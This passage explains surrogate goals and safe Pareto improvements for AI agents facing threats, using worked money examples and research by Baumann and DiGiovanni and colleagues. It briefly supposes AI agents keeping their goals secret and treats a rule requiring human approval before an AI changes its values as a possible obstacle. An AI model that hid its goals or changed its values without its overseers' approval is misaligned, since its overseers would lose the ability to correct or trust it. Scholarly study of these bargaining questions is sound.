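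The experiment tested only how targets respond to threats, since no threatener had to choose between the two threats. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Whether threateners would change targets

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent minds. An agent that already has a surrogate goal would rather keep it secret, because anyone who learns of it can exploit it. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it. If Alice thinks Bob is bluffing, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements, which leaves him no worse off than before. AI systems may convince her more easily than people would, because she might be able to simulate them, and developers could build in the surrogate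 goal from the start.

Even if Alice believes in the surrogate goal, she has no reason to prefer it when both threats cost her the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda suggests making the surrogate threat cost her slightly less. If burning $95 worried Bob's agent as much as $100 of advertisements, Alice's average gain would rise from $140 to $142.

The right discount is hard to find, because Alice may know her own costs better than Bob does. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. If Alice owns the local newspaper, for example, the advertisements might cost her only $20. A discount large enough to make her switch would also make extortion very cheap for everyone else. She may want to run the advertisements anyway if they bring her customers. A surrogate goal can deflect only instrumental cruelty, because someone who wants Bob to suffer for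 its own sake will not accept a harmless substitute.

Alice might also make more threats. Baumann notes that an extortionist may prefer threatening to make a platinum sphere because death threats are illegal. Bob loses an average of $180 from each surrogate threat and $380 from each ordinary one, so he would be worse off if Alice made more than about twice as many threats. Surrogate goals are most useful against the worst threats. If a carried-out ordinary threat would cost Bob $10,000 instead of $500, he could face over twenty times as many surrogate threats and still be better off.

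A further difficulty arises when many agents want to prevent suffering. A threat to create suffering puts pressure on all of them, whereas a threat to simulate clouds affects only those with the surrogate goal of preventing such simulations. Baumann describes the same problem for a woman whose relatives also want her to live. The relatives could all adopt her surrogate goal, but each might prefer a rarer one that attracts fewer threats.

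### When agents have reason to take part

Bob could also undermine the arrangement by making his agent refuse more often, since a carried-out threat can no longer hurt him. But if the agent gave in to only 20% of threats to burn money, Alice would lose $20 on average by making them, and would go back to threats involving advertisements. The agent therefore has to keep bargaining as if the harm were real. When both sides can make demands, each may also be tempted to demand more because failure now does less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to take part only if this does not encourage the other side to demand more.

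*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to renegotiate. The agents are computer programs that can read each other's code. If both are willing to renegotiate, they first predict the result of bargaining as usual. If that result would be wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they act as they would have without renegotiating.

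In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. The first person values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, the second values them the other way round, and both value slot 3 at 1. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. If both assistants fall back on slot 3, each person gets 1.

An agent loses nothing by offering to renegotiate, as long as others do not bargain harder against it for doing so. DiGiovanni and colleagues' proof assumes that agents are certain others will not. The two sides might still insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. The paper's partial solution is for each side to accept at least a fallback that gives the other no more than it would get by conceding completely. In the meeting example, this fallback is worth 1 to each person. It does not reward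 aggressive demands, and it ensures neither side does worse than if it had conceded.

The proof also assumes that the agents commit independently and can check exactly how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers may accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

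### Why people have rarely done this

Human conflicts offer a few rough parallels. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, a custom among North American Plains peoples in which a warrior could win honour by touching an enemy without killing him. Baumann suggests that anger at flag burning might work a little like a surrogate goal, though presumably nobody designed it for that purpose.

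The main obstacle is that people have little control over what they care about. A mother cannot make herself dread the burning of banknotes as much as the death of her kidnapped child, and the kidnapper would not believe her if she said she did. Governments also find it hard to bind their successors, and voters would be unlikely to forgive a government that gave up a province because an enemy had threatened to burn its own money. Single combat has a similar weakness, because an army whose champion loses can still attack.

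Bob could reduce the difficulty by hiring a human negotiator and cutting her fee whenever Alice burned money. The negotiator would then care about the burning even though Bob did not. But Alice would have to trust that Bob was not secretly paying the negotiator to hold out.
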